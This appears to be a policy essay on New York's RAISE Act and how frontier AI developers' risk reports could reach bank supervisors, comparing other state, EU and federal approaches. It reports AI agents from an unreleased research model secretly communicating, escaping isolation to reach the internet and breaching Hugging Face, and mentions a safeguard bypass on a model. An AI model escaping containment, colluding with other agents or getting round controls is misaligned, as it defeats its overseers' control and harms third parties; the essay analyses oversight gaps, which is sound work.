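Suppose a large developer discovers on 10 January 2027 that a new model can break into a widely used payments program without human help. The developer postpones the release and continues testing. Amalgamated uses that program, and its FIS agent runs on an older model.

DFS would not learn of the discovery through the bank, because Amalgamated has no contract for the new model and FIS does not use it either. An examiner who read the bank's vendor file in February could find nothing wrong with it. If a criminal later used a similar model to break into the bank, Amalgamated would have to report the attack within 72 hours, and DFS would first learn of the danger from that report.

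The developer would not have to report the discovery within 72 hours either. Under the Act, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

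A capability that researchers have only observed in a test fits none of these. The developer would still have to follow its framework, which might require tighter security around the weights or a review before its own staff used the model widely.

DIGIT might first hear of the capability in a quarterly summary. If that is due on 31 March, the office would have waited 80 days. The summary has to cover only risks from the developer's internal use, so the developer could argue that an assessment of what criminals might do with a released model belongs in the release report instead. If it released the model on 1 March, that report could appear the same day, so banks would receive the warning just as criminals gained access to the model. The developer could warn the maker of the payments program earlier, much as Anthropic gave software makers early access to Mythos, but the Act doesn't require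 it.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow in a way that matters to banks. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, it also requires the model to act with "no meaningful human oversight". A criminal who directed a model step by step to steal $2 billion might therefore fall outside the definition, because a human oversaw the attack.

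OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 would have been a difficult case under these rules. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) explains that most of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face.

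No death or injury was reported, so the case for a mandatory report would depend on deception. OpenAI could say that the agents exploited an oversight in the test without deceiving anyone. DIGIT could answer that the agents secretly got around OpenAI's controls, and that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not escape. Legislators evidently had loss of control in mind, but an agent can escape without clearly triggering the duty to report.

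The RAISE Act 2.0, a bill introduced in late October, would fill much of this gap. It would require developers to report a significant increase in a model's risk within 72 hours, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). In the payments example, DIGIT would receive the report by 13 January, 77 days before the quarterly summary. Independent examiners licensed by the state would check the developer's safety practices and risk assessments. DIGIT could limit the computing power a developer uses for training and automated research if necessary to reduce catastrophic risks, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop a model's deployment in New York.

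A House bill introduced in June would create a similar duty, requiring frontier AI developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

Earlier reports would help only if someone at DIGIT could judge them. In November Hochul launched a research centre with more than 80 scientists to test advanced AI independently, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). The centre could give the state some of the expertise that bank examiners lack, but under the current Act a developer could refuse to let it test an unreleased model.

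### Where the duties should fall

Supporters of regulating how organisations use AI point out that the harm from a fault depends on how the model is used. A model that misreads one invoice in ten is a nuisance if an accountant checks every invoice, but dangerous if it can release payments by itself. An insurance examiner knows which decisions can leave a family without cover, whereas the developer may not know that an insurer is using its model for claims. Rules on use also apply whichever model the institution picks, including a free one from a small or foreign company that New York would struggle to regulate.

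Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer some support for this approach, among others, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on the models' capabilities. They regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence. If they are right, a supervisor who makes banks install updates faster and keep people able to take over from an agent may reduce more harm than one who reads developers' risk assessments. Those measures would protect banks against a model from any developer.

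However, only the developer could fix the tampered model in the earlier example, no matter how resilient the bank was. Rules on how institutions use models also do not apply when a developer runs an unreleased model for its own research, as OpenAI was doing before the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should focus on the company instead of particular models or uses. It suggests deciding which companies to cover by a measure such as spending on AI research and development, because a threshold based on training computation can become outdated as methods change. Some of the danger also comes from the company's wider conduct, such as how it guards its research or uses models internally, which a rule that begins when a particular model goes on sale would miss.

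The RAISE Act identifies frontier models by the computation used to train them, then uses revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties. A well-funded company with no product could therefore train a very powerful model and avoid most of the Act. The RAISE Act 2.0 would move closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal by covering frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, whatever their revenue.

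Companies that modify someone else's model make it harder to separate developers from users. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines these companies. They can undo the original developer's safety work by making a model more capable or removing its safeguards. A law could regulate them too, but they are numerous and varied, and the burden could discourage useful work. The paper concludes that the original developers will probably need duties to reduce the risks of later modification, for example by restricting which changes customers can make. It also allows for direct rules on companies that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

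The RAISE Act mostly leaves such companies out, because its coverage depends on how much computation the developer itself used. If FIS lightly retrained a frontier model to recognise money laundering, it would probably not become a frontier developer, even if the retraining damaged a safeguard. DFS would have to address the problem through FIS's customers. This is a fair argument for keeping both kinds of duty, since a bank can at least ask its vendor what changes the vendor made to the model.

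Critics of developer rules also worry that smaller companies will struggle to comply. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. New York's revenue threshold reduces this problem by sparing smaller companies most of the work. A White House official raised a different objection, telling Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American companies. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so the Act may have to survive a lawsuit before anyone can judge how well it works.

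### Passing information between the two routes

Bank examiners may not see what developers report, even though DIGIT is part of DFS. The reporting section, New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), requires the office to restrict reports on internal use to "personnel authorized to know the information" but does not specify whether that includes bank examiners. The superintendent oversees both groups and could presumably authorise a few examiners to read the reports, but the department would have to choose to do so.

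A summary explaining how a model broke into a payments program would be very useful to a thief, and developers might write less candidly if they expected many people to read it. DFS could therefore keep the details inside DIGIT and send banks a general instruction to update the program within a week, without naming the developer or describing the method.

New York could also share information with other states. Under the Act, DIGIT may send incident reports and summaries to other government bodies, and the copies it sends are exempt from New York's public records law. Narayan proposes sharing the safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, which could give states a secure channel without new legislation. The idea is attractive because state agencies supervise most American banks, but few states have an office that receives reports from developers. Ohio's banking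 department, for example, might learn of a risk that none of its banks could have discovered.

The platform would not improve the reports themselves. If a developer did not have to report the payments capability to New York, there would be nothing to share. Recipients would also need staff who could tell a serious finding from a minor one, and each new recipient would make a leak more likely. A sensible start might be to share warnings widely and full reports only with states that have the staff to assess them.

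Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation and provide it directly to companies that plan to integrate a model into their own AI systems. The documentation must enable those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties. It also covers matters such as acceptable uses and the type and origin of the training data. Regulators can request a more detailed version that includes test results.

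If FIS offered a European version of its agent, FIS would be entitled to the documentation, and a bank that only used the agent would have to ask FIS for it. Article 53 also protects trade secrets, and it would not oblige a developer to tell FIS about a model it has not put on the market. The documentation could help a vendor choose a suitable model and pass on the right warnings, but a bank supervisor would have to get it from the vendor, the bank or another authority.

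### Illinois's audits and Washington's improvised restrictions

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws in California and Illinois on safety frameworks and incident reports. From 2028, Illinois will go further than New York by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a developer had followed its published framework, which DIGIT can't easily do from the developer's own reports. The value of these audits will depend on how much access auditors get and whether developers can choose lenient ones.

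The federal government acted faster than any of these laws, but without a settled procedure. In June, Amazon told officials about a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, which could expose the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reported that Anthropic then had 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. The government imposed export controls, and the company took both models offline.

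Amazon had brought its concern to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it. The warning reached the government partly through its ties to the financial industry, but the remedy was an order to the developer. A bank examination could not have produced that result in 90 minutes. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research company FAR.AI, said the process felt "very ad hoc".

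The government intervened again before OpenAI released GPT-5.6. PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI made major changes to its new Sol model at the government's request. Both companies protested that the restrictions were excessive for the safety problems involved. They had a commercial interest in saying so, but without a published standard, outsiders could not easily judge whether they were right.

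Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told Axios that release is a poor time for the main safety check. A company about to launch will press everyone to hurry, and a model can leak or be misused by staff before its release. Toner would rather have someone assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. New York's confidential summaries follow a similar schedule, but the developer carries out the assessment itself.

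By July the White House was considering a permanent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. It would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so frontier developers would come under a financial regulator, as in New York. Bloomberg's sources said the plan was meant partly to satisfy Wall Street firms that wanted less cyber risk from AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed something similar, with voluntary reviews before release that could later become compulsory. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency that could, from the start, block releases.
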